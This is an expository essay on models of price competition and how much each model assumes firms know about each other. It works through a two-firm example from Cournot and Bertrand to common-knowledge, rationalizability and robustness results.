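# Pricing games without common knowledge: what models of price competition assume that firms know

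## What a pricing game is and what firms must know to play it

A pricing game is a mathematical model of a market in which a small number of firms set prices and each firm's sales depend on its rivals' prices as well as its own. Economists use these models to explain why some markets have high markups and, in merger cases, to estimate what the combined firm would charge. An economist has to specify the firms, the prices each can choose, a demand function for each product (how many units it sells at every combination of prices) and the firms' costs. In game theory's general terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out, the firms are the players, their prices are the strategies, and their profits, determined by demand and costs, are the payoffs.

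The firms choose their prices without first seeing each other's. A monopolist only has to know its own customers and costs, but a firm with a rival also has to predict what the rival will charge, which depends on what the rival expects the firm to charge. Most of the theory of price competition deals with this circularity by assuming that firms know a great deal about each other.

In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two owners of mineral springs who each choose how much water to sell, and in 1883 Joseph Bertrand objected that firms choose prices, not quantities. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, traces the models from there to Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 let the two products differ (in his case, by shop location). A firm that cuts its price slightly then wins some of its rival's customers but not all of them, and its sales change smoothly with its price. Such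 products are called "differentiated", and their pricing game is the easiest to work through by hand.

### The running example

Pindyck (2009), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, works with two firms whose demand curves mirror each other:

q1 = 12 − 2p1 + p2

q2 = 12 − 2p2 + p1

Here p1 and p2 are the prices and q1 and q2 the quantities sold. If firm 1 raises its price by 1, it sells two fewer units and firm 2 sells one more, so total sales fall by one.

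Let c1 be what it costs firm 1 to make one unit. Its profit is the margin times the quantity, (p1 − c1)(12 − 2p1 + p2). Hold p2 fixed and ask how profit changes as p1 rises: the slope is 12 − 4p1 + p2 + 2c1. Profit peaks where this slope is zero, which gives

p1 = 3 + c1/2 + p2/4.

This is firm 1's best response, the price that earns it the most given what it expects firm 2 to charge. Firm 1 raises its price by half of any rise in its own cost and by a quarter of any rise in firm 2's price. Firm 2's best response has the same form, p2 = 3 + c2/2 + p1/4.

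A Nash equilibrium is a set of prices, one per firm, each a best response to the others. John Nash's original wording of 1950, which Streb quotes, has one combination of strategies "countering" another when every player in it does as well as possible against the other players in the old combination; an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. In the example this means solving the two best-response equations together, and the solution is

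p1 = 4 + 8c1/15 + 2c2/15,

with the same formula, costs swapped, for firm 2. If both costs are zero, both firms charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. (Pindyck also does the sum with a fixed cost of 20 per firm, which leaves a profit of 12. Fixed costs don't affect the price, so they can stay out of it.)

The two firms could do better by both charging 6, since each would sell 6 units and earn 36. But if firm 2 charges 6, firm 1's best response is 4.5, at which it sells 9 units and earns 40.5 while firm 2's earnings drop to 27. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others, so nothing stops either firm from undercutting a price of 6.

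Economists argued for a century after Cournot about why firms would arrive at the equilibrium, which is a price of 4 in the example, and Streb credits Nash with two different answers. If the players know the structure of the game, they can solve it as above, predict each other's choice and go straight to the equilibrium. Otherwise, they may still reach it by adjusting their strategies towards whatever pays better. Suppose both firms start at 6 and each keeps responding to the other's last price. They go to 4.5, then 4.125, then about 4.03, and the gap to 4 shrinks by three quarters at every step. Neither firm has to know anything about its rival's costs. But the process takes time and repeated rounds in a market that doesn't change, and each firm acts as if its rival's price will stay put even though it has just watched that price move, which was more or less the complaint against Cournot.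 A firm that must set one price now, or that faces a rival for the first time, can only reason its way to the equilibrium, and to do that it must know a lot about the game.

### Complete information and common knowledge

The standard assumption is complete information, under which every firm knows the whole game, including its rivals' costs and profits, and this is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, describe this assumption as the starting point for analyzing such games. Textbooks cover it in very few words. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on imperfect competition, lists the firms, their costs and the demand they face, and then defines the game by "Assuming all of the above is commonly known".

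"Commonly known" is a much stronger condition than "known to everybody". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with several people at a barbecue who have sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy people have wiped their faces. If there are two messy people, each already sees a messy face, so everyone already knows what the cook announces. But when neither wipes at the first ring, each can infer that the other sees a second messy face, which must be their own, and both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could draw that conclusion. The announcement changes what they do by changing only what each knows about the other's knowledge.

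David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to his definition, as reproduced in Vromen's *Reasoning with reasons* (2023), a fact is common knowledge in a group if there is a state of affairs, called a basis, such that everyone has reason to believe the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe it holds, and the basis indicates the fact to everyone. For example, a regulator could provide a basis by reading out two firms' costs at a hearing that both attend. If the firms also have reason to think they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, these conditions produce the endless chain of reasons to believe that the other firm has reason to believe the fact, and so on. Critics object that nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs about beliefs, but Lewis's definition only requires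 people to have reasons for these beliefs, even if they never form them. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge" because the definition doesn't guarantee that what the group has reason to believe is true.

Economists mostly use the definition of common knowledge from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976), which comes with a finite test. The test takes the possible states of the world and, for each person, groups together the states that this person cannot tell apart. A state is reachable from the true state if a chain of states connects the two and someone, possibly a different person at each step, cannot tell each state from the next. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every reachable state.

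The test can be applied to costs using three states. In state X, firm 1's cost is 0 and firm 2 has found this out. In state Y, the cost is 0 but firm 2 has not found out. In state Z, the cost is 3 and firm 2 has not found out. Firm 1 knows its own cost but not whether firm 2 has discovered it, so it cannot tell X from Y. An uninformed firm 2 cannot tell Y from Z. If X is the true state, both firms know that firm 1's cost is 0. But firm 1 considers Y possible, and in Y firm 2 would consider Z possible, so firm 1 doesn't know that firm 2 knows the cost. Since Z is reachable from X and the cost in Z is 3, it is not common knowledge in X that the cost is 0.

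Aumann's main theorem is that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have different evidence. This can fail if each merely knows the other's current probability. In Aumann's four-state example, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, even though each knows the other's figure.

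Brandenburger and Dekel define knowing something as assigning it probability one. This is convenient for pricing because probabilities can then describe both a firm that knows its rival's cost and a firm that has only a rough idea of it.

### Not knowing the rival's cost and not knowing its price

Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty a player may face. Structural uncertainty concerns the game itself, such as a rival's cost or demand. Strategic uncertainty concerns what the other players will do, and it can remain even when there is no doubt about the game.

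In the running example, suppose firm 1 thinks firm 2's cost is either 0 or 3. Firm 2's best response is then either 3 + p1/4 or 4.5 + p1/4, and firm 1 could find out which from a leaked cost sheet. But even if firm 1 knows the cost is 0, it cannot work out from the cost alone what firm 2 will charge. Firm 2 will charge 4 if it expects firm 1 to charge 4, and 4.5 if it expects firm 1 to charge 6. It might also charge 6 itself in the hope that firm 1 will do the same.

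Assuming that everyone is rational, and that this too is common knowledge, does not always help. Andersson and colleagues point out that even in games with a single Nash equilibrium it generally leaves players without clear guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can yield or stand firm and both do worst if both stand firm. With its payoffs, a player who thinks the other will yield with probability above two thirds should stand firm. If both think so, both stand firm and both get nothing, and neither has reasoned badly. (Pricing games differ in how much room they leave for this, which depends on which prices are rationalizable, meaning that they survive repeated removal of prices that are a best response to nothing still possible.)

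Firm 1's profit rises linearly with p2, so if it maximises expected profit it only needs the average of the prices it thinks firm 2 might charge. Its best response is p1 = 3 + c1/2 + (expected p2)/4. An error of 1 in the forecast shifts firm 1's price by 0.25 and lowers its profit by 0.125, out of 32. In this one-shot game, what firm 1 knows about its rival's costs, customers and reasoning is useful only for forecasting that average. Assuming complete information is one way to produce the forecast, and it is the one that requires firms to know the most.

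### What has to be true for both firms to charge 4

*Common Knowledge* (Geanakoplos 1992) treats common knowledge of events, of actions, of optimisation and of rationality as separate hypotheses. It is useful to separate the assumptions behind the price of 4 in the same way. For firm 1 to reach this price by reasoning, all of the following must hold, and the matching conditions must hold for firm 2.

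- Firm 1 knows its own demand curve and its own cost. This is the least controversial item, but it is not trivial, since the curve includes how many customers switch when the rival changes its price. Pindyck has an exam question in which two snowmobile makers both underestimate how readily buyers switch between their brands. If both commission studies and learn the truth, both cut their prices and both end up worse off.

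- Firm 1 knows firm 2's demand curve. Pindyck works out what happens if it doesn't. Each firm knows how sensitive its own customers are to its price but assumes the standard figure of 2 for the rival's, and also assumes that the rival thinks the same of it. If the true figure for both is 4, each firm expects the other to charge 4 and itself charges 2, where full knowledge would have led both to 1.71. They earn 12 each instead of 11.75, so ignorance does them a small favour. If the true figure is 1, they charge 8 instead of 12 and earn 96 instead of 144. (Pindyck notes that this is a shortcut: a full treatment would give each firm a probability distribution over the rival's figure.)

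- Firm 1 knows firm 2's cost. If c2 is 3 instead of 0, and this is common knowledge, firm 2 charges 5.6 and firm 1 charges 4.4.

- Firm 1 knows that firm 2 is rational, in the narrow sense that it aims at profit and picks a best response to what it expects. A rival that keeps its price at 6 out of habit, or because its managers add a fixed markup to some accounting figure, has the same costs and customers as before, but firm 1 should now charge 4.5.

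- Firm 1 knows what firm 2 knows, including what firm 2 knows about firm 1. To forecast firm 2's price, firm 1 needs firm 2's forecast of its own price, which in turn contains firm 2's idea of firm 1's forecast, and so on. With zero costs the chain of reasoning adds up to 3 + 3/4 + 3/16 + …, and the sum is 4 only if every link is in place.

An example shows how the last item can fail. Both costs are zero and both firms know it, but firm 1 wrongly believes that firm 2 thinks firm 1's cost is 3 and takes that figure to be common knowledge. Firm 1 therefore expects firm 2 to charge 4.4, and it charges 4.1 instead of 4, even though neither firm is wrong about any cost, any customer or anyone's rationality. If firm 2 does charge 4, the mistake lowers firm 1's profit only from 32 to 31.98. The loss is this small partly because, with these demand curves, each firm responds only weakly to the other,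 so it may be larger in other pricing games.

Theorems and decision analysis can establish what a firm should charge when one of these conditions fails. Simulations can show where prices settle when sellers know nothing about their rivals' profits and learn from their own. Researchers need laboratory experiments, market data and surveys of managers to find out whether real sellers behave in any of these ways.

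## Price models in which everything is common knowledge

In the running example the two products differ, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. In the oldest price models, buyers see no difference between the products and all buy from the cheaper firm. Suppose that buyers split evenly if the prices are equal, both firms' costs are zero, and total demand at price p is 24 − 2p, which is what the two firms in the running example sell in total when both charge p.

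### Undercutting down to cost

If both firms charge 6, they share the market and earn 36 each, as before. But if firm 1 charges 5.99, it gets every buyer and earns almost 72. Firm 2 can then charge 5.98, and the firms have the same reason to undercut each other at every price above cost. Once both charge exactly what a unit costs them, neither gains by changing its price, because a higher price would lose it all its customers and a lower one would lose it money on every sale. Textbooks call this Bertrand competition and conclude that two firms are enough to bring the price down to cost.

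The price stops falling sooner when costs are unequal. If firm 1's cost is 0 and firm 2's is 3, firm 1 charges just under 3, sells 18 units and earns 54, while firm 2 sells nothing. Firm 1 has to know firm 2's cost rather precisely to do this. If it believes the cost is 4 and charges 3.99, firm 2 can take the whole market at any price between 3 and 3.99, and firm 1's profit drops from 54 to zero. When products are identical, a firm can lose all its profit through a forecasting error that would hardly matter if the products differed.

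It is doubtful that Bertrand proposed this model in 1883 as a correction to Cournot, as the usual account says. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*, prints Bertrand's review in English and finds no such model in it. Bertrand thought the two spring owners would do best to agree on a price. If they undercut each other instead, he wrote, there would be "no limit to the downward movement" and so no solution. Irving Fisher, in 1898, supposed that each seller takes the other's price as fixed and concluded that they would undersell each other as long as any profit remained. But he added that no businessman assumes his rival's price will stay constant, any more than a chess player assumes that his opponent will not interfere.

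Fisher's sellers only need to see each other's current price and undercut it. In the modern version, both firms set their prices once, at the same time, so neither can see the other's price first. They need common knowledge of each other's costs instead.

### Limited capacity and prices that never settle

Undercutting is profitable because the cheaper firm can serve every customer. Francis Edgeworth, in an 1897 article that he republished in English in 1925, limited how much each seller could supply. Nakano (2026) sets out his argument in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"*. Each seller starts at the monopoly price with half of the customers. One cuts its price slightly to attract the other's customers, the other responds, and the price falls. But neither can supply the whole market, so at some point a seller earns more by raising its price and selling to the buyers its rival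 cannot supply. Then the undercutting starts again. Edgeworth concluded that the price would "vibrate irregularly for an indefinite length of time" (quoted in Magnan de Bornier).

Suppose each firm in the example can supply at most 10 units. The result then depends on which buyers the cheaper firm serves. Dixon, an economist who worked on these games in the 1980s, distinguishes two rules. Under the rule he traces to Richard Levitan and Martin Shubik, the cheaper firm serves the buyers willing to pay most. Its 10 units are subtracted from total demand, so the higher-priced firm can sell 14 − 2p. That firm's best price is 3.5, at which it sells 7 units and earns 24.5. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival sells all 10 of its units, which earns more than 24.5 only if the rival charges more than 2.45. So the price falls gradually to 2.45, jumps to 3.5 and starts falling again. Under Edgeworth's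 own rule, the cheaper firm serves a random cross-section of buyers, which leaves its rival some of those willing to pay most. The price then jumps back to 6 and falls gradually to about 3.14.

If the firms choose simultaneously there can be no cycle, since neither sees a price to react to. There is also no pair of fixed prices that are best responses to each other. Levitan and Shubik (1970), in *Price Duopoly and Capacity Constraints*, a paper they published in a journal in 1972, solved the game by letting firms randomise. Each firm draws its price from a probability distribution, chosen so that the other firm earns the same at every price it might use. In the example, let F(p) be the probability that the rival charges less than p. A firm that charges p expects to earn

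p × [10 × (1 − F(p)) + (14 − 2p) × F(p)],

and this has to equal 24.5 at every price in use, which gives

F(p) = (10p − 24.5) / (2p(p − 2)).

This rises from 0 at a price of 2.45 to 1 at a price of 3.5. Each firm charges less than 2.61 about half the time, and its average price is 2.67.

Firm 1 therefore doesn't know what firm 2 will charge, but it does know the exact odds of each price. Calculating those odds requires both firms' costs and capacities, the demand curve and the rule for sharing out buyers, all of which must be common knowledge. Firm 2's odds are the ones that leave firm 1 indifferent, so firm 2 must know firm 1's profits to get them right. Yet firm 2 has no reason of its own to choose those odds, because every price in the range earns it the same profit. Edgeworth's sellers need only the rival's current price and an idea of how many buyers the rival will leave them. Nakano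 argues that Edgeworth meant his cycle as a process without any equilibrium, in contrast to a 1988 model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which firms' equilibrium strategies produce price cycles.

The predicted price depends heavily on capacity. If each firm can supply only 8 units, neither gains by undercutting, and both charge 4. If each can supply 24, the price is back at zero. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2005), in *Beckmann's Edgeworth-Bertrand Duopoly Example Revisited*, also find that the average price falls as capacity grows, in a version of the game that Martin Beckmann had solved. (Games in which the cost per unit rises with output can have many equilibrium prices instead.) So even when the firms know everything about the game, the predicted price can be anything from 0 to 4, depending on market details that an outside economist may find hard to measure.

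Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, describe two attitudes to this sort of sensitivity. Sceptics take only a general lesson from the one-shot models of Cournot and Bertrand, which is that firms that take account of each other may end up with an outcome that is bad for all of them. They think nobody should draw conclusions from the finer details. Others think the details track real differences between markets, and that Cournot's model describes investment in capacity while Bertrand's describes the pricing that follows. Bagwell and Wolinsky give the example of two governments that each back an exporter. Both governments subsidise the exporters if they choose quantities, and tax them if they choose prices for differentiated products.

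There is also some evidence against the assumption that firms know each other's capacities. Somogyi, Vergote and Virag point out in *Price competition with capacity uncertainty* that large firms charge more than small ones in the standard models, but significantly less than small, capacity-constrained rivals in plenty of data. When they make each firm's capacity private information, they find conditions under which the only equilibrium has prices falling with capacity, as in the data. This doesn't prove that real firms don't know each other's capacities, since something else could produce the same pattern, but the models with common knowledge do get the relationship between capacity and price backwards in these cases.

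### Management-science models of the 1970s

Some management scientists in the 1970s wrote models to help a manager choose one product's price, whereas economists studying a whole market have to explain every firm's price. Rao and Shakun (1972), in *A Quasi-Game Theory Approach to Pricing*, asked how to price a product entering a market where price is the only indicator of quality. A buyer may turn down a product there for being too cheap, so a price cut can lose customers. Rao and Shakun begin with hypotheses about how an individual customer behaves and add up the customers to get the demand for a product at each price. They then derive the best pricing policies using "game theoretic thinking and assumptions about brand behavior".

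Those assumptions are presumably why they call the approach "quasi-game theory". In a full game, a rival's price is derived from the rival's own costs and profits. Here it comes at least partly from assumptions about the brands, and these can greatly change which price is best. In the running example with differentiated products, an entrant should charge 6 if it assumes the existing firm will match whatever it charges, but 4.5 if it assumes the existing firm will stay at 6. The equilibrium price is 4.

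*A Mathematical Model for Price Promotions*, a later paper in the same journal, starts from the same view of price and quality and works out promotions for a premium brand under various assumptions about its competitors. A manager can use this to see how much the advice depends on what rivals do, but still has to decide which assumption to believe. *Introduction to a Dedicated Issue on Game Theory and Gaming* (1972) opened the issue that carried Rao and Shakun's article. That issue also contained a paper on bargaining with incomplete information, so the same readers were already being introduced to methods for handling private information.

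Despite its title, *A Competitive Pricing Model* (Mesak and Clelland, 1979) presents a demand model. It predicts what happens to the sales of one brand of a cheap, frequently bought product after a set of price increases, using assumptions about how individual consumers buy. In the running example, it would correspond to the equation for q1: if the two prices rise from 4 and 4 to 5 and 4.5, firm 1's sales fall from 8 to 6.5. The calculation doesn't explain why firm 2 raised its price by 0.5, or show whether it would have done so had firm 1 stayed at 4. The model has no best responses or equilibrium, and it needs no assumption about what firms know about each other.

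They tested the model on data, and in the one application they report, it performed "somewhat better than a simple regression model." This modestly supports their account of buyers but doesn't test whether firms set equilibrium prices. A firm with a good demand model still needs to forecast its rivals' prices. Marketing researchers later took that forecast from equilibrium theory. *Competitive Price and Positioning Strategies* (Hauser, 1988) did so for brands that can change their prices more easily than their market position.

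### Repeated pricing and the threat of retaliation

The equilibrium prices so far all come from models in which firms compete only once. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied firms that compete in a "supergame", a game repeated without a fixed end. In his strategy, as Green and Porter (1984) summarise it in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, firms keep to an agreed output. If the market price drops below the level this output should produce, they infer that somebody has cheated and return to the one-shot equilibrium for good. If firms care enough about future profits, cheating is unprofitable, and the agreement holds without a court or contract to enforce it.

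The same reasoning works for prices. In the running example, each firm charges 6 and earns 36 per period. A firm that cheats charges 4.5 and earns 40.5 for one period, and from then on each firm charges 4 and earns 32. Let d be the value today of one unit of profit next period. Staying at 6 is worth 36/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 40.5 + 32d/(1 − d), so the agreement holds if d is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

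Firm 1 can rely on this only if it knows firm 2's d and the profits that went into the 0.53. It is easy to misjudge how those profits depend on costs. If firm 2's cost were 3 instead of 0, for example, it would gain nothing by cheating, since 6 would already be its best response to 6. *Supergames*, a textbook treatment of repeated games, notes that such strategies generally succeed only if the game and the players' preferences are common knowledge, and that few real games meet this condition exactly. The future also has to be open-ended. If the last period is common knowledge, the threat fails in that period and therefore in each earlier one, as it does in the chain-store game about entry.

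Even when all of this holds, the theory doesn't determine a single price. In the example, any common price between 4 and 8 earns both firms more than 32, and sufficiently patient firms can sustain any such price by the same threat. Each firm could know everything about the other's costs and patience and still not know which of these prices the other expects.

### Price wars without cheating

In Friedman's model, a price drop would reveal any cheating, so no firm cheats and none has to carry out its threat. Green and Porter wanted to explain why cartels do have price wars. In their model, firms sell identical goods and choose output, and the market sets the price. Each firm sees that price and its own output but not its rivals' output. Demand also varies randomly, and no firm observes this directly, so a low price could mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak.

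The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, they hold their output down. When it falls below, they all produce the larger Cournot quantities for a fixed number of periods (T − 1 in the formula below) and then return to the restricted output. Let M be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, N its expected profit in a price-war period, F the chance that a normal period sets off a war, and d the value of next period's profit as before. The firm's expected profits, discounted to the present, add up to

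N/(1 − d) + (M − N)/(1 − d + (d − d^T)F).

A firm that produces a bit more than its share raises M, but it also raises F, because more output lowers the price towards the trigger. The agreement holds when the two effects cancel at the agreed output. The output that maximises joint profit may not satisfy this condition. When firms choose the best trigger and war length, they give up some profit in normal periods to make wars rarer and shorter.

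In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that the others have kept to their quotas, so it knows that any fall in price is due to weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they didn't respond to low prices, each would have an incentive to overproduce in normal periods. Green and Porter illustrate the timing with a trade association that circulates prices weekly. If a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting each week and lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one a year.

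Green and Porter assume that firms don't know their rivals' output or the state of demand, but that all other information about the industry is public. They note that Nash equilibrium requires firms to have "an accurate idea of their competitor's cost functions". Without that, a firm that saw a low price might conclude that a rival's costs had fallen and the rival had expanded, and it could no longer be sure that everybody had kept to the agreement. The firms must also share the trigger price and the length of the price war, and Green and Porter think an explicit agreement is the natural way to do this. They acknowledge that the structural assumptions are quite restrictive, but they consider the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s a good fit, since Porter's estimates for it are close to the figures in the weekly example.

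### The models compared

The prices below use zero costs and the demand curves from the examples.

| Model | What the firms know | What they don't know | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated products, one meeting | Costs, demand and each other's rationality, as common knowledge | Nothing they can't work out | 4 |
| Bertrand, modern version | The same, with identical products | Nothing they can't work out | Cost, so 0 |
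| Edgeworth, 10 units each | The rival's current price and the demand it leaves over | How the rival will react | None that lasts: a cycle between 6 and about 3.14 |
| Levitan and Shubik, 10 units each | Costs, demand, capacities and the rule for sharing out buyers, as common knowledge | The price the rival will draw, though they know the odds | Random between 2.45 and 3.5, average 2.67 |
| Rao and Shakun | The entrant has a model of buyers and assumptions about brands | Whether those assumptions are right | The entrant's best price, given the assumptions |
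| Mesak and Clelland | No assumption about firms; the analyst has a list of price increases and a model of buyers | Why rivals chose their increases | None: the model predicts one brand's sales |
| Friedman, applied to differentiated products | Costs, demand and patience, as common knowledge, and past conduct | Which of many equilibria the rival expects | Any common price between 4 and 8, if firms are patient enough |
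| Green and Porter | Costs, the structure of demand and the trigger rule, as common knowledge, and the market price | Rivals' output and the current state of demand | High in normal periods, with occasional price wars |

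## How much of the result depends on common knowledge

Two firms can reach an equilibrium without common knowledge of the game, and in some pricing games common knowledge isn't enough for them to reach one. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by observing that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices are a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. So firm 1 doesn't need to know firm 2's cost, or whether firm 2 is rational, if it knows that firm 2 will charge 4.

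Firms that set prices at the same time rarely know each other's price. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also consider players who have only a conjecture, a probability for each action the other might take. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know both payoff functions, know that both are rational and know each other's conjecture. Neither player has to know that the other knows these things.

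The running example with zero costs shows why. Suppose firm 1 expects firm 2 to charge 5 on average, and firm 2 knows this. Firm 2 also knows firm 1's profits and that firm 1 is rational, so it must expect firm 1 to charge 3 + 5/4 = 4.25. But firm 1 knows that firm 2 expects 4.25, so firm 1 must expect firm 2 to charge 3 + 4.25/4, or about 4.06, which contradicts the 5 it started with. Only an expectation of 4 avoids a contradiction.

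Conjectures also help to make sense of the random prices in Levitan and Shubik's model, where firm 2 had no reason of its own to choose the right odds. If the odds describe firm 1's uncertainty about a price that firm 2 has already settled on, nobody has to randomise. (Aumann and Brandenburger assume a finite list of actions, so prices would have to be in whole cents, say.)

With three or more players, the result needs stronger assumptions, because firms 1 and 2 may have different conjectures about firm 3. It then isn't clear which conjecture should count as firm 3's part of the equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore assume that the players have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information does, and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Every player still has to know the payoffs and that all the players are rational, but these facts don't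 have to be common knowledge.

Without these conditions, players' conjectures may not form an equilibrium even if they agree about each player taken separately. In one of their examples, two players each show heads or tails, and a third, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Everyone gives each coin an even chance of heads. In equilibrium the coins are independent and match half the time, so Matt should take the sure 2. But Matt bets, because he thinks the coins match three times out of four, which makes the bet worth 2.25. All three know each other's conjectures, they share a common prior, and their rationality is common knowledge, yet their conjectures are not an equilibrium. The equivalent in a pricing game is a firm that expects its two rivals' prices to move together.

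Aumann wrote in 1987 that the common knowledge assumption "underlies all of game theory and much of economic theory", but he and Brandenburger retracted that claim in this paper. Their conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, since players can also reach one by accident. The hard condition for a firm to meet is knowing its rival's conjecture. As an example of how a player might know this, Aumann and Brandenburger suggest a car buyer who has seen the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, but they don't want to make too much of the example. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* expresses dissatisfaction with justifications of Nash equilibrium of this kind, partly because of the common prior.

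### Ruling out prices step by step

A firm that doesn't know its rival's conjecture can still rule out some prices. Bernheim and Pearce worked out which strategies players can rule out in this way, in separate papers in the July 1984 issue of *Econometrica*. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) argued that rationality alone doesn't require players to play a Nash equilibrium. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) examined what follows from the players' rationality and information. Both arrived at the set of rationalizable strategies, which in a pricing game are prices.

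In the running example with zero costs, 12 is a natural upper limit, because a firm that charges 12 sells nothing unless its rival charges even more. Whatever price between 0 and 12 firm 1 expects, its best response is between 3 and 6. If firm 1 knows firm 2's profits and knows that firm 2 is rational, it can expect a price between 3 and 6 in turn, and its own best response is then between 3.75 and 4.5. If it also knows that firm 2 knows the same about firm 1, the range is 3.94 to 4.13. Each further step leaves a range a quarter as wide, and 4 is the only price that survives every step. (At the extremes, the demand formula gives the more expensive firm negative sales. Replacing these with zero leaves the upper limit after the first step at 6.)

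Finding the exact equilibrium price takes infinitely many steps, but a firm that knows only its rival's profits and that its rival is rational will already charge within 0.5 of that price. If firm 2 charges 4, an error of 0.5 lowers firm 1's profit only from 32 to 31.5.

Level-k reasoning uses the same steps but stops after a fixed number of them. A level-0 firm doesn't reason about its rival, a level-1 firm best-responds to a level-0 rival, a level-2 firm to a level-1 rival, and so on. If level 0 charges 12, the next three levels charge 6, 4.5 and 4.125. The economist has to assume what level 0 does, though this matters less at each higher level. If level 0 charges 0 instead, the prices are 3, 3.75 and 3.94. No firm in this model needs common knowledge, but each is wrong about its rival unless the rival reasons exactly one step less. Two level-2 firms would each charge 4.5 and expect the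 other to charge 6. Each would earn 33.75, compared with 32 in equilibrium.

The range shrinks to a single price in many other pricing games. Roberts and Milgrom (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, study games in which each player wants to do more when it expects the others to do more, as when a firm raises its price because it expects higher prices from its rivals. They prove that the rationalizable strategies in these games have the same upper and lower bounds as the Nash equilibria. If a pricing game of this kind has only one equilibrium, its prices are the only rationalizable ones, however many firms there are.

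*Rationalizability* (Battigalli 2023) shows that quantity competition is different. Suppose firms with zero costs choose how much to produce of an identical good, and total demand is 24 − 2p. A firm's best output is then 12 minus half of its rivals' total output, so no firm produces more than 12, the monopoly output. With two firms, this rules out outputs below 6, then above 9, then below 7.5, and so on until only the equilibrium output of 8 remains. With three firms, the process stops after the first step. A firm can still expect its two rivals to produce 12 each, in which case it should produce nothing, or expect them to produce nothing, in which case it should produce 12. Every output from 0 to 12 therefore remains possible, even if the firms' costs and rationality are common knowledge.

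### Identical products and Bertrand's result

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't work for price competition either if the products are identical and both firms have the same constant unit cost. Take zero costs and total demand of 24 − 2p again. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to charge 0, firm 1 earns nothing whatever it charges, so every price is a best response to 0. That includes 0 itself, so the reasoning never rules out 0, and therefore never rules out any other price.

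For example, firm 1 might charge 5.99 because it expects firm 2 to charge 6. It might expect this because it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1 to charge 0 and so sees no way to make a profit. These beliefs are consistent with common knowledge of costs, demand and rationality. Bertrand's result also requires the firms to know each other's conjectures, or to have some other reason to expect a price equal to cost.

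Common knowledge of rationality excludes only strongly dominated choices, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. It doesn't exclude a price of 0, which is only "weakly dominated" because it earns nothing for certain, while a somewhat higher price might earn something. As Asheim and Dufwenberg point out, a rationalizable strategy can be weakly dominated. Excluding weakly dominated prices as well wouldn't restore Bertrand's result, because the equilibrium price would be among the first excluded.

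### Small doubts about the rival's price

Another test of an equilibrium is whether firms would stay near it if they were slightly unsure of each other's prices. In *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in price competition*, Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010) assume each firm believes that its rival's price equals the price the rival actually charges plus t times a random error, drawn for instance from a normal distribution. For a given t, they find prices at which each firm maximises its expected profit under this belief, and then they let t shrink to zero. An equilibrium is robust to strategic uncertainty if these prices converge to it. Firms in this test never set their own prices by mistake.

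Bertrand's equilibrium passes the test, even though its price is weakly dominated. A firm that is unsure of its rival's price charges a little more than cost, because it can't lose by doing so and might gain. This markup disappears as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. With normal errors, both firms in the example charge about 1.12 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.12 if it is 0.1.

The test is more useful in Dastidar's 1995 model, which has a range of equilibrium prices. The products are identical, each extra unit costs more to make than the last, and each firm must serve every customer who comes to it, as the law requires of some utilities. Andersson and colleagues give an example in which total demand is 10 − p and making q units costs a firm q²/2. Every common price from 2 to 30/7 (about 4.29) is then an equilibrium. If both firms charge 3, each sells 3.5 units and earns 4.375.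 A firm that charges more sells nothing, and a firm that undercuts has to supply all 7 units, which bring in 21 but cost 24.5. Below 2, firms lose money even on half the market. Above 30/7, serving the whole market earns more than serving half of it, so firms gain by undercutting.

Andersson and colleagues prove that only one of these equilibrium prices, 10/3, survives small doubts about the rival's price. This is because a firm whose beliefs are spread smoothly over a range of rival prices gives zero probability to an exact tie. It expects either to charge more than its rival and sell nothing, or to charge less and serve everybody.

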